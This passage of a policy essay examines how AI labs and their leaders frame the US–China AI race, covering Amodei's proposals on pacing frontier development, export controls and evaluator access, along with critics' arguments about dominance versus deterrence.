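Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google want democracies to stay ahead. In February 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, Hassabis and a Google colleague wrote that democracies should lead AI development. A month later OpenAI told the White House that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for policies that would spread American AI abroad. Neither company explained how long a lead it needed or what it would do if a rival built dangerous AI.

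Meta instead concluded from the same rivalry that American models should be open. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that closing them wouldn't keep them from China, because spies could steal them, and that an open ecosystem would give America and its allies a more lasting advantage. But when a company publishes its weights, its rivals can use them too, so this plan leaves little lead to give up by slowing down.

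Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the US government in January 2025 to promote American AI abroad before Chinese products took hold. That November, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejected the idea of a race to AGI and said the company aimed to build superintelligence that serves people and stays under their control. The two statements can both be sincere, because Smith was talking about markets and Suleyman about the goal of the research.

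Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and founded xAI within months. In his reply to Amodei, he gives no more detail about what xAI would do with a lead or how much of that lead it would give up.

### What has happened since September

Trump hosted Xi Jinping later in September, and the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The two governments reached this modest result while Chinese models were six or seven months behind American ones, so they apparently didn't need the much larger lead that Anthropic had thought would help such talks.

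In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei welcomed the hotline. He also reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, because they have valuable secrets to protect. Evaluators who see less than employees do will find it harder to confirm that a company is slowing down.

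In the November essay, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. It would require companies to assess their risks, submit to testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He called this an early outline, but he was more specific on China, asking Congress for three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Congress could therefore easily pass the restrictions on China first and leave the limits on American companies for later.

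Amodei continued to call a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His September plan had included a full pause as the highest level of agreement with China. thezvi asked him to state plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show whether he wants the lead mainly as a substitute for an agreement he thinks America can't get, or wants America to build powerful AI even if China stopped.

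### Dominance or deterrence

Critics who see a bid for dominance can point to Anthropic's own words. The May paper calls for a "commanding lead" and says democracies already have "the tools for AI dominance". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an EA Forum post, argues that Amodei overlooks the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and lead both to arm. Bauschard shares Katzke and Futerman's fear that an overwhelming American lead could provoke China to strike first, and mentions Taiwan as a possible target.

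Bauschard also objects that Amodei, like Aschenbrenner, says too little about the factories and materials needed to turn better AI into military power. This objection weakens both the charge of seeking dominance and Amodei's fear of China, because no one can dominate an industrial power with an AI lead that isn't enough to defeat it.

Anthropic defends itself by saying that it wants to deny China certain tools and deter aggression, but hopes for peaceful relations and does not wish to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. Amodei's coalition would be open to any country that met its standards. None of his published plans includes an attack on a Chinese data centre, whereas the Harrises recommended disrupting Chinese projects from the start. Withholding chips also doesn't take away anything China already has.

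A June 2026 report complicates this defence. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says that Anthropic had reportedly placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, "presumably against China and Iran". If the report is correct, the company's work for the government goes beyond denial, although ordinary espionage is very different from sabotaging a rival's AI.

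The threat that chip controls pose to China depends mostly on how powerful AI becomes. If AI is an ordinary industrial technology, the controls are a trade restriction that makes China somewhat poorer. If a three-year lead really would be like Marines fighting swordsmen, keeping China behind decides which country could defeat the other, whatever the controls' supporters intend. Chinese officials who believe Amodei's forecasts therefore have reason to be alarmed, even if they think he is honest about his motives.

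Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by KPBS, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if America also restricted China's access to computing power. Salib's answer is to use the threat of throttling to get an agreement that binds both countries. Amodei's November essay supports talks while "holding the line on export controls", which gives China less to gain from agreeing.
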